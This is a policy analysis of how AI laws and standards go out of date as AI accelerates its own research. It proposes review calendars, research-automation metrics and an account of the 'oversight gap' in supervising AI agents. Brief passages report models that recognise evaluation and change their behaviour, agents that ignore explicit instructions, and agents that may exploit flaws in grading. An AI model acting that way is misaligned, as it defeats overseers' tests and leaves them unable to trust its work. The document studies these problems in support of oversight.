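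California's review is more frequent but narrow. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The department considers international and federal standards and comments from interested parties, among other things (McGuireWoods, 2025). The legislature wanted the review because it expected the definitions to become outdated. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that as computing gets cheaper and investment continues, more models will cross the fixed line of 10^26 operations, and a law written for a few rich companies could come to cover many more.

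Illinois has a broader review that starts later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act keeps the yearly report, which can recommend changes to any part of the law. Latham & Watkins describe the act's thresholds as materially identical to those in California and in New York's RAISE Act, but they may not stay that way. If California changes its threshold in 2027, the first scheduled recommendation in Illinois will come two years later, and a developer could meanwhile be covered by one law but not the other. In New York, the governor announced in December 2025 that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would report every year. Such reports can prompt amendments, but reporting on developers is different from reconsidering the definitions that determine who counts as a developer.

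The companies' own documents are reviewed more often than most of the laws behind them. Under the EU code, signatories must reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the bill with amendments worked in, before final passage) requires the same of large frontier developers and gives them 30 days to publish any material change with a justification. Much of the detail that goes out of date is in these frameworks, so the yearly reassessment may do more to keep practice current than anything in the table. However, the frameworks are revised by the same companies that have to comply with them.

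### How long a revision takes

California's yearly review produces only recommendations, as Goodwin (2025) notes, and lawmakers are free to ignore them. Even if lawmakers act at once on a recommendation delivered on 1 January 2027, an ordinary bill passed that year takes effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. The definitions that the governor signed in September 2025 would therefore stand for about 27 months, despite the yearly review.

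The best-documented delay is in the European harmonised standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. In May 2023 the Commission asked for them by the end of April 2025. The committees missed that date, leaving companies without the detail they needed to meet duties due to begin in August 2026. The recitals of the Omnibus cite "the delayed preparation of standards", along with member states' slowness in setting up authorities, as reasons the compliance burden was heavier than legislators had expected.

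Legislators then postponed the deadline. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the need to have the standards ready as a reason. Duties for listed high-risk uses were delayed by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, were delayed by a year, to August 2028. Companies will first have to comply about four and a half years after the Commission's request.

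AI research had little to do with this delay. The committees had to get national delegations to agree on a whole set of new documents while the law those documents were meant to support was still being negotiated. Revising an existing standard ought to be quicker, so four and a half years is closer to a worst case than a typical one. The case does show that when drafting runs late, the duties tend to be postponed until the standard is ready.

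The Omnibus was much faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, Parliament adopted its text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, and the Council followed on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Eight months is quick for European legislation, but the institutions finished only days before the August deadline, and most revisions have no such deadline.

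The Act lets the Commission change some technical details more quickly, including the compute threshold for systemic risk, through delegated acts. The Commission makes these rules itself, and they take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months (either can extend this by another three). Preparing a delegated act also takes time, so six months from start to finish would be fast.

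ISO and IEC are among the slowest to update their standards. National members get about five months to vote in a systematic review, and a project to revise a standard normally takes 18 to 36 months. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. If its committee starts the review on the last permitted date and then takes the full three years to revise the standard, the new edition will come out in 2032. A committee can start earlier, and for AI it probably should.

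### The staleness calculation

If a is the acceleration factor and T the number of years between reviews, then

progress between reviews, in years at the old rate = a × T.

If AI progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, METR's estimate for Anthropic, a three-year review cycle covers as much progress as 5.7 years did at the old rate. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives a range of 4.5 to 8.4 years. At the 1.9 estimate, the AI Act's four-year evaluation cycle covers 7.6 years of progress at the old rate, and ISO's five-year maximum covers 9.5.

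By the same formula, a body that reviewed its standard every 12 months at the old pace would now have to review it every 12 / 1.9 = 6.3 months to keep it as current as before. Over METR's interval, the time between reviews would be between 4.3 and 8 months.

This leaves out the revision, during which the old text stays in force. If D is the time from the start of the review to the new text, then

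progress before replacement = a × (T + D).

If a standards body reviews a text yearly and then takes nine months to draft and adopt a replacement, the old text stays in force for 21 months. With progress at 1.9 times the old rate, that equals about 40 months of progress at the old rate. This assumes the text was up to date when it took effect. If its drafters settled their evidence when they began writing, nine months earlier, the text will be 30 months old by the time it is replaced, equivalent to 57 months at the old rate.

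Drafting time also limits what more frequent reviews can achieve. Before the acceleration, the body in this example tolerated 21 months of progress between texts. To keep to that limit at an acceleration factor of 1.9, it needs a new text every 21 / 1.9 = 11 months. Drafting takes nine of those, so the next review has to begin two months after the last text came into force. Once the factor passes 21 / 9, or about 2.3, drafting alone takes too long to stay within the limit, however often the body reviews. METR's confidence interval extends well beyond 2.3. A body in this position gains more from cutting a month of drafting time than from any change to its calendar. At a factor of 2.3, cutting D to four months would leave about five months between one text coming into force and the start of the next review.

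### Where the formula breaks

The calculation assumes a constant factor, which nobody expects. Suppose the factor is 1.9 in the first year of a three-year cycle and then falls back to 1. The cycle would then contain 3.9 years of progress at the old rate. If the factor instead grows by half each year, the total is about 9 years. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that, at the extreme, some economic models show automated research compressing many years of progress into months. At ten times the old rate, a decade of progress would occur between yearly reviews, and no committee could keep up by meeting more often.

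The estimated speed-up factor also changes. Mowshowitz recalls that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its document for Claude Opus 5.5. At 1.5, a body that wanted to match the old yearly pace would hold reviews every eight months, and at METR's 1.9 it would hold them a little over six months apart. A government that wrote either interval into law would have had an outdated number within weeks.

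The factor of 1.9 describes one company and was measured partly on models it has not released. A standard that binds every frontier developer should arguably use the rate of the frontier as a whole. Epoch AI found no further speed-up there after 2024, which makes the factor 1, and METR got 1.4 when it pooled Anthropic's models with those of other developers. With these factors, a three-year review cycle allows 3 or 4.2 years of progress at the earlier pace, instead of 5.7. The case for using 1.9 is that the danger may come from whichever company is moving fastest, and would first arise in its unreleased models.

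METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that the old rate may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was a fifth higher than the one METR measured for 2024 and 2025, the factor drops to about 1.6 and the three-year figure to 4.8.

The formula's weakest assumption is that standards age steadily. A safeguard usually works until some model can defeat it. On Anthropic's index, models gained 15.5 points a year before November 2025 and 28.8 points a year after. A safeguard that fails after a 20-point gain would have lasted more than 15 months at the older rate, so a yearly review would have come in time. At the newer rate it lasts about eight months and fails before the review. If it fails after a 40-point gain, a yearly review comes in time at either rate. The formula is useful for comparing review calendars, but to know whether a given safeguard will hold until its next review,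 somebody has to estimate how far current models are from defeating it.

### The International AI Safety Report

One international body has already decided that a yearly report is too slow. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, summarises the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The first edition appeared in January 2025. That October, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) announced a shorter "Key Update" between editions.

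They cited specific changes since the first edition. Reasoning models were new then, and their significance was unclear. Nine months later, every major developer was training them. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25%. The best systems' time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. These figures are now well out of date.

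A second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November 2025, and the second full edition came out in February 2026. The longest wait for new material that year was therefore about eight and a half months instead of twelve. Neither update revised the whole report. The October one covered capabilities and their implications for risk, which had changed most, and left the rest for the next edition.

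METR places the acceleration at Anthropic after October 2025, so the International AI Safety Report found a yearly cycle too slow even at what METR counts as the old rate. A Key Update is also much easier to publish at short notice than a rule, because it summarises evidence and binds nobody. It needs no transition period, and no company can sue over it.

### Does faster progress make standards stale?

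The calculation measures progress, but there are several reasons to doubt that it also measures how outdated a standard has become.

Broad duties such as SB 53's still apply when techniques change, and so do duties that refer to outcomes. The engrossed Illinois bill defines a catastrophic risk by its results, chiefly death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The bill also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, so the duty can stay current as those standards and practices change.

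This has a limit, because an outcome duty still needs a test for who owes it. In Illinois, California and New York, that test is a count of training operations, which can cover too much or too little. Orrick worries that it will cover too many companies as computing gets cheaper. Bengio and colleagues found the opposite problem in 2025, when capabilities rose largely without larger training runs, so a dangerous model might fall below the threshold. The Department of Technology can recommend raising or lowering the number, but no single number fixes both errors. Faster progress does harm this part of the standard, although the duty itself remains sound.

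Evidence of compliance can also become less reliable over time. A company satisfies an outcome duty by showing, mostly through tests, that it has assessed and reduced a risk. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory studies in which some models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. If this becomes common, a company could follow a procedure that was good practice two years earlier and learn much less from it, even though the law had not changed.

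Capability is also a poor measure of risk. The update reports that GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown software vulnerabilities, compared with seven for GPT-4.1. Attackers can exploit such flaws and defenders can repair them, and the update takes no position on which side gained more. The success rate on realistic workplace tasks, such as simulated customer service, was still below 40%. When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, they could not rule out that their models were dangerous, though none had shown that they were. If progress doubled on an index of mostly checkable tasks, the risk in a particular field could therefore stay almost unchanged or more than double.

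Standards also go out of date when AI isn't speeding up research. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when by all accounts AI was doing little AI research, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

In a more recent example, the Omnibus adds two bans to the Act, one on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both apply from December 2026. The recitals cite "technological and societal developments" since 2024 and the widespread use of "nudification" apps. Software had been able to make such images for years before that, but more people had gained access to it, a change that a capability index would not have detected. The recitals also cite the yearly review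 in Article 112, so the calendar was at least part of the legal case for the bans.

So a standard can become outdated without faster progress, and may stay current despite it. Faster progress is most likely to outdate text that depends on what the most capable models can do, including tests, containment measures and capability proxies such as compute. For most other text, a review calendar that is too slow today was already too slow in 2024, so the case for changing it doesn't depend on whether METR's factor is right.

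Frequent changes to a standard also cause problems. A company that must redesign its safeguards every few months never operates under settled rules, and neither do the people who check it. The engrossed Illinois bill requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. An auditor would struggle to judge a company's year against a text that had changed three times during it.

### What a fixed cycle can still serve

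A standards body doesn't have to put its whole standard on one cycle. For each part, it can ask how much old-rate progress that part can absorb before it misleads people. If S is that tolerance, the longest safe interval between reviews is

T = S / a − D.

The tolerances and revision times below are illustrative and based roughly on the cases above. Revision times are short for anything an agency can change without legislation.

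| Part of the standard | Tolerance (S) | Revision time (D) | Interval at a = 1 | At 1.9 | At 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core duties, harm thresholds, penalties | 15 years | 2 years | 13 years | 5.9 years | 3.4 years |
| Definitions and lists of uses | 5 years | 1 year | 4 years | 20 months | 9 months |
| Compute thresholds | 2 years | 6 months | 18 months | 7 months | 2.6 months |
| Test methods and containment measures | 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | Under 2 weeks | None |

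Different tolerances would probably leave the rows in the same order. Core duties can stay on the AI Act's existing four-year cycle, at least at METR's central estimate. At the top of METR's range, four years is slightly too long, but shortening the cycle is hardly urgent for text of that kind. The same is true of enforcement arrangements, which Article 112 also puts on a four-year cycle, because they depend much more on budgets, staffing and court decisions than on the latest model.

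A yearly review suits definitions and lists of uses, provided that a revision follows within about a year. The yearly reviews of banned practices in Europe and of definitions in California are therefore about right in principle, but a legislature may do nothing in the year after a recommendation.

A compute threshold is a borderline case. An agency that can change the number itself, as the Commission can, could feasibly review it twice a year. California's legislature passes most of its bills once a year, so the state would have to let an agency set the number or accept that it will often be wrong.

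No fixed review calendar suits test methods and containment measures. Even at the old rate they needed a review every six months, which none of the laws in the first table provides. At 1.9, the next review falls due almost as soon as the last revision is finished. A legislature can leave such details to company frameworks or agency guidance, which are faster to revise, but somebody still has to notice when a test has stopped working, and with a yearly review that could take eleven months.

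## Choosing which research metrics to collect

A standards body needs regular information from inside AI companies to tell, between reviews, whether its tests and safeguards still work. This includes how much of their research the companies have automated and how fast that research is advancing. A government could ask for dozens of figures on this. Some are already in the companies' accounts but are easy to misread, while others would be very informative but take months of experiments to produce. Companies may also have good reason to keep some figures from their rivals.

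### Fourteen metrics, seven of them about automation and pace

The most complete list is the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from monitoring daily research work and four from company records. Seven of the metrics are mostly about human oversight of automated work. This table lists the other seven, with Chan and colleagues' ratings of how easy each is to collect and how sensitive it is.

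| Metric | What it measures | What a change would suggest | Ease | Sensitivity | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on AI research tasks | Share of test tasks that AI completes | Higher scores: AI could take over more work | High | Low | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Comparisons of AI, humans and mixed teams | Results of each on the same tasks | AI alone does best: humans add little on those tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
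| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed score | Faster fall: faster progress | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | AI's help may not be the cause |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of AI's help | Higher estimates: more automation | High | Low | People tend to overestimate |
| Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Fewer researchers: AI is replacing them | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Numbers may rise until automation is nearly complete |
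| Distribution of compute | Computing power by use | More for the company's own AI agents: more automation | Moderate to high | High | Customer demand also shifts the shares |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Higher share: AI is replacing staff | High | Moderate | Bigger training runs also raise it |

Chan and colleagues advise collecting several metrics together, because no single metric tracks automation closely. Most also record automation only after it has happened.

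A small change in any of these metrics can matter much more late in the process than a large one did early on, so it would be a mistake to treat any of them as the distance left to full automation. By Amdahl's law, if AI did its share of the work instantly, raising that share from 90% to 95% would double the pace of research, just as raising it from zero to 50% would.

### Tests of what AI can do

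The cheapest experiments give a model tasks such as fixing a bug, replicating a published paper or picking which of several ideas to test. Companies already run many of these tests and publish the results, though they may leave out the bad ones. The tests can also provide early warning of automation, because a model has to be capable of a task before researchers can delegate it. If a test set includes both safety and capabilities research, a standards body can see which one AI is getting better at faster.

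Most existing tests cover software engineering, with clear goals and quick feedback. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for generating research ideas or setting strategy. A realistic test would need the code, data and records of past experiments that a real laboratory has. These are either secret or so public that models may have trained on them. Good tests also become outdated quickly. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations.

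Kirgis and colleagues tried to test the harder work with their experiment, in which authors rejected the papers that agents had written on those authors' research questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls the method a "shadow evaluation", because the agent shadows a study that is not yet public. The team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs and learned things that a success rate would have hidden, for instance that the agents ignored explicit instructions about exploration time and paper length. A government could pay for a few such studies a year, but hardly for one every month.

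Comparisons with humans are also expensive. Ideally, researchers give the same tasks to people working alone, AI working alone and mixed teams. If the mixed teams do best, humans still contribute something, but what they contribute depends on the rules of the experiment. For example, the result is evidence that checking helps if the humans checked the AI's output, but not if the humans and the AI split the tasks and worked separately.

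The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives an example in an August 2026 report. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. The gap is striking, but two people are a tiny sample, and without a mixed team we can't tell whether a researcher working with the models would have done better still. Trials with more people are hard to compare from year to year because the participants differ. METR also expects these trials to become more expensive, because the extra effort of doing the tasks without AI keeps growing. Where a human score already exists, though, adding the AI's score costs almost nothing.

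Compute efficiency is directly useful to anyone who maintains a legal compute threshold, because the threshold must halve each time efficiency doubles to keep covering the same models. Measuring efficiency properly might require a company to train models solely for that purpose, but Chan and colleagues think partial estimates from existing training runs would still be informative.

The gain is hard to explain because better algorithms, better data and larger scale can all produce it. Some improvements also help larger models more. One study that Chan and colleagues cite compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. So a company could appear to have found better algorithms when all it did was train larger models.

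### Why self-reports are weak

A staff survey costs little, and researchers know things about their work that no log contains. But they are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points.

One problem with asking "How much more productive are you?" is that the question has at least two meanings. It can be about speed, which is how much longer today's tasks would have taken without AI, or value, which is how much more useful work the person gets done. These differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have bothered to do.

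Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends one of those hours having an AI build a chart tool that would have taken her 20 hours by hand but is worth only two hours of her ordinary work to the project. In the other 39 hours, AI makes her 1.2 times as fast, so she does 46.8 hours' worth of ordinary work. Her gain is (20 + 46.8) / 40, or about 1.7 times, when measured by speed, but (2 + 46.8) / 40, or about 1.2 times, when measured by value. Only the second figure is relevant to whether research is advancing faster.

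Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers about both speed and value. The median speed gain was 3 times. METR asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Two of these questions should have produced nearly the same answer but did not. METR's own staff, who know about the 40-point error, reported the lowest value gains of any group. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may well be skewed.

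METR then examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. It was suspicious of two more claims, and lacked the information to judge another two. The seventh person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than in value.

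In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current, AI-assisted tasks would take by hand, which inflates the answer. Earlier surveys at the company were also small, with fewer than 20 respondents for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A rise from one poll to the next may still be informative if the question and the respondents stay the same. Even then, Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it, in which case the survey no longer captures the gain.

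Surveys can instead ask what people would give up to keep the tools. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would sacrifice 29% of a month's salary, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the benefit of faster work goes to the employer. OpenAI avoided that problem in its November report by asking staff about their team's resources. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers were all hypothetical, though, and METR suggests actually taking away some people's access for a month.

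### Counting people, computing power and money

Company records don't depend on opinion, but they are harder to interpret than they look. Headcount could rise even at a company that is automating quickly, because AI may make each researcher more valuable before full automation. It would fall if AI replaced researchers one for one. Toner and colleagues add that companies might sideline staff long before dismissing them, and suggest looking for changes in the mix of roles, such as a company laying off junior engineers while it hires research scientists.

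Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the spread of performance, since a widening gap between the best researchers and the rest could be a sign that AI tools have become very powerful for those who use them well. OpenAI's data on agent spending give only a crude idea of this spread, because heavy use is a poor measure of good research. Researchers at the 90th percentile spent about 12 times as much as the median in mid-August, 7 times in September and 10 times in October. OpenAI describes the heaviest users as pulling further ahead, but although the gap grew between September and October, it was still smaller than in mid-August.

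The distribution of compute is probably the most useful company record and the one companies guard most closely. It shows how much computing power goes to training, experiments, serving customers and internal inference, meaning the company's own use of its models for tasks such as coding. If internal inference grows much faster than inference for customers, the company is probably automating its work and not just expanding. The figures would also help answer Tadepalli's question about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra compute for experiments.

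OpenAI published a small piece of this breakdown in September. After it restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Someone who saw only the total would have seen little change.

Capital share is the simplest to compute:

capital share = research compute spending / total research spending × 100.

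As AI takes over work from people, money is expected to move from salaries to the machines that run the AI. A hypothetical company that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff, with no other research costs, has a capital share of 6 / 8, or 75%. If it spends $12 billion on compute and $2.4 billion on staff a year later, the share rises to 12 / 14.4, or 83%.

That increase can happen without any automation. Suppose $0.5 billion of the first year's compute spending went to running AI agents. If the company put all the new money into a bigger training run and its researchers worked exactly as before, its spending on agents would have fallen from 25 cents to 21 cents per dollar of staff cost. If it had instead raised its spending on agents to $4 billion, that figure would have risen to $1.67. The capital share is 83% in both cases, and it would also be 83% if chip prices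 had doubled and the company had bought no more computing power than before.

The capital share can also stay flat while a company automates more of its research. If the company had doubled its staff costs to $4 billion to keep its best researchers, the share would have stayed at 75%, no matter how much work it had given to agents. The capital share is therefore of little use without a breakdown of the compute.

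### Where the other lists differ

Toner and colleagues drew their list of indicators from the Georgetown workshop and marked those that seemed especially easy to collect or especially valuable. Three indicators received both marks: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of research progress such as compute efficiency, and researchers' impressions. They marked the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies delegate to AI as especially valuable, but not as especially easy to collect.

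Employment patterns and the distribution of research spending got neither mark, although Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute distribution and capital share relatively straightforward for a company to track. Both assessments can be right, because the figures are easy for a company to compile but hard for an outsider to obtain in a consistent form, and they are ambiguous even then.

Toner and colleagues also include a metric missing from Chan's 14, the gap between the best model a company uses internally and the best it has released. They rate it as easy to collect. It is also valuable to a standards body, because a public capability index doesn't cover models that only the developer's staff can use.

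IFP's August 2026 list builds on the Georgetown one and covers much more. It has five categories: general capabilities and the science behind them, capabilities relevant to AI research, each company's automation, its risk management and incidents, and the documents that set out how its models should behave. Under automation, IFP wants each company to break its progress down into the contributions of early training, later training, algorithms and data, and to state the ratio of compute for AI-designed experiments to compute for human-designed ones. These figures would come close to showing how much of the acceleration is due to AI. But producing them depends on companies being able to separate the contributions, which METR struggled to do at Anthropic even with staff inside the company.

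IFP also differs from Chan and colleagues on secrecy. IFP thinks companies should publish most of this information, though it opposes a legal mandate for the research metrics. It argues that the leading American and Chinese companies already know the industry-wide technical facts, and that the public interest outweighs the commercial sensitivity of the rest. Chan and colleagues would have governments collect data on compute distribution and capital share in confidence, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Totals may not hide much, because there are so few frontier developers and each can subtract its own figure.

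Whichever list a government uses, it needs a common description of the work that AI is taking over. Epoch AI's *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes one modelled on O∗NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. O∗NET itself is too coarse, because its closest entry to a frontier AI researcher includes tasks as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software.

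Epoch AI instead lists over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rates how far AI has automated each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, "Leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Epoch AI admits its ratings are subjective. It also warns that AI might advance in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

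### What OpenAI and Anthropic already publish

OpenAI has released the most detail. Its September report sorts the output of its coding agents into Epoch AI's categories. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small part of the output. Some of the simplest evidence was that attendance fell at the office hours several teams held for colleagues with technical problems. One team stopped holding them so that it could work on other system improvements.

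The November report's headline figure was that agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same months. OpenAI explained in September that an AI classifier reviews researchers' sessions with agents, estimates how long a human would need for each task and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excludes sessions whose outcome is uncertain, which probably favours the agents, because success is harder to judge in more open-ended research.

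The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved coding systems that serve models to users. The Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

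With differences this large, an average can rise even if the agents don't improve. If half of the delegated tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the combined rate would be 52%. If researchers then changed the mix to 80% monitoring, it would rise to 68%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The average can also understate improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

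OpenAI's spending figures rose even faster. At the prices it charges customers, the median researcher used over $600 of agent work a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that daily spending had levelled off at around $150 to $165 in early July and then risen sharply. His best guess was that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, much of the jump reflects the arrival of one model. List prices also differ from what it costs OpenAI to run the agents.

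OpenAI also counts agent-workdays, each of which is eight hours of agent running time. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), in Fortune, described this as more than three days of "research output". But running time is an input, and an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the count. For October, OpenAI reported 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, which is not directly comparable with 3.1 because the earlier figure is per human workday. For someone who works five days a week, the October figure comes to about eight per human workday.

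So far the results have grown much more slowly than the inputs. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. Even if the two versions of the index were identical, that would be a speed-up of only about 17%, over a period in which agent use multiplied. Some of the benefit may appear only in later models. Until it does, spending on agents is a poor guide to how fast a standard is becoming outdated.

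OpenAI's interviews address more directly who does the research. The company's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers who worked on early training had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own, but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Toner and colleagues had proposed a similar indicator, the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. A handful of interviews is too few for a statistic, but after each release every developer could ask its staff whether the main ideas came from people or AI.

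Naam complains that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI. Anthropic's main publication on the subject is a September 2026 index of how far it has automated its research. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision, similar to level 4 of Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work.

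OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI has automated more. OpenAI counts only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, that fall within a certain range of lengths, and that have a clear outcome. Anthropic's percentage covers all of its research work, including everything that people still do themselves. OpenAI judges whether the agent succeeded, while Anthropic rates how much of the work Claude did and how closely humans were involved. Anthropic can therefore count a task as led by Claude even if a human corrected Claude along the way, whereas OpenAI's figure for unaided success presumably excludes such a task.

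The agents' success rate and the share of all work done by AI can move in opposite directions. For example, a laboratory might have 100 equal tasks a month and delegate 50 to agents, which complete 23. The success rate is 46%, and AI has done 23% of the work. If the researchers delegate only the 30 easiest tasks the next month and the agents complete 20, the success rate rises to 67%, but AI's share of the work falls to 20%.

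### A starter set

A government starting from nothing could ask each frontier developer for four things every quarter. A yearly request would be too slow, because the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents quadrupled in about two months.

The government should start by collecting research spending, with staff costs broken down by team and compute costs by use. Internal inference and experiments should be listed separately. Companies already track these amounts. The government can use them to calculate the capital share and see whether bigger training runs or more agents caused a change in it. The figures are commercially sensitive, so the government would probably have to accept them in confidence.

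The next request covers the tasks that researchers delegate, grouped by Epoch AI's categories and by length. For each category, the company would report how many tasks people did themselves, how many they gave to agents, how many the agents completed and how often a human stepped in. A government can use these numbers to calculate a success rate like OpenAI's and agents' share of all work, a measure similar in scope to Anthropic's. It can also hold the mix of tasks constant when comparing quarters. This is the most expensive of the requests, but OpenAI has shown that a company can collect much of the data from logs.

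The third request is for the best internal model's scores on an agreed set of tests, the date staff began using it, and the computing power used to train it. Without a measure of results, a government might mistake a surge in spending for a surge in progress. The scores also cover models that the public cannot yet use, and after a year or two the compute figures would give a rough estimate of efficiency.

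The last is a short survey, worded the same way at every company. It would ask research managers how much more valuable AI makes their teams' work, and who contributed the main ideas behind the latest model. METR recommends asking managers because their estimates may be better grounded than those of the people doing the work. The answers will still be unreliable, but they may be the only early information on research judgement, which hardly any tests measure.

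Controlled trials and shadow evaluations are too slow for a quarterly return, so a government would do better to pay independent researchers to run one or two a year. The return can also leave out speed estimates like those in the Slack polls. Automation is probably speeding up research if internal inference, the share of work done by agents and the scores of internal models all accelerate in the same quarters. If only internal inference accelerates, the company may just be spending more on agents.

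## Finding out how companies oversee automated research

A regulator can tell from figures on agents, spending and test scores that AI is doing more of the research, but not whether anybody checks the work. Chan and colleagues designed the other seven of their 14 metrics mostly to find that out. Five of those seven cover how a company supervises its agents from day to day, and they make a reasonable outline for a disclosure.

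### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as the extent to which a company understands the research process and uses that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. The oversight gap is the oversight the research needs minus the oversight it gets. Oversight capacity is how much oversight the company could achieve with its current staff, expertise and monitoring tools, whether or not it uses them.

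Suppose agents write 600 changes a week that need review. The engineers have time to review 500, but with a release approaching they review only 300, leaving a gap of 300. The company could close 200 of that gap immediately with its existing capacity, but it would need more reviewers or better tools for the other 100. Whether it uses its existing capacity depends on its priorities, and IFP worries that competition will push companies to invest in capabilities ahead of monitoring.

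Automation can increase the need for oversight. Agents may make more errors than people do, or exploit flaws in how their work is graded. If research speeds up, each decision matters more, because training the next model could increase capability more than it does today. Agents also produce far more work to check. TechRadar notes that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people must work hard to correct.

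The volume of agents' work is already hard to keep up with. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median AI use in the company's research department, measured by output, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that by mid-October, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once and more than a tenth were running at least 16. In October the agents ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, so a researcher who spent eight hours a day only on review would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of an agent's work.

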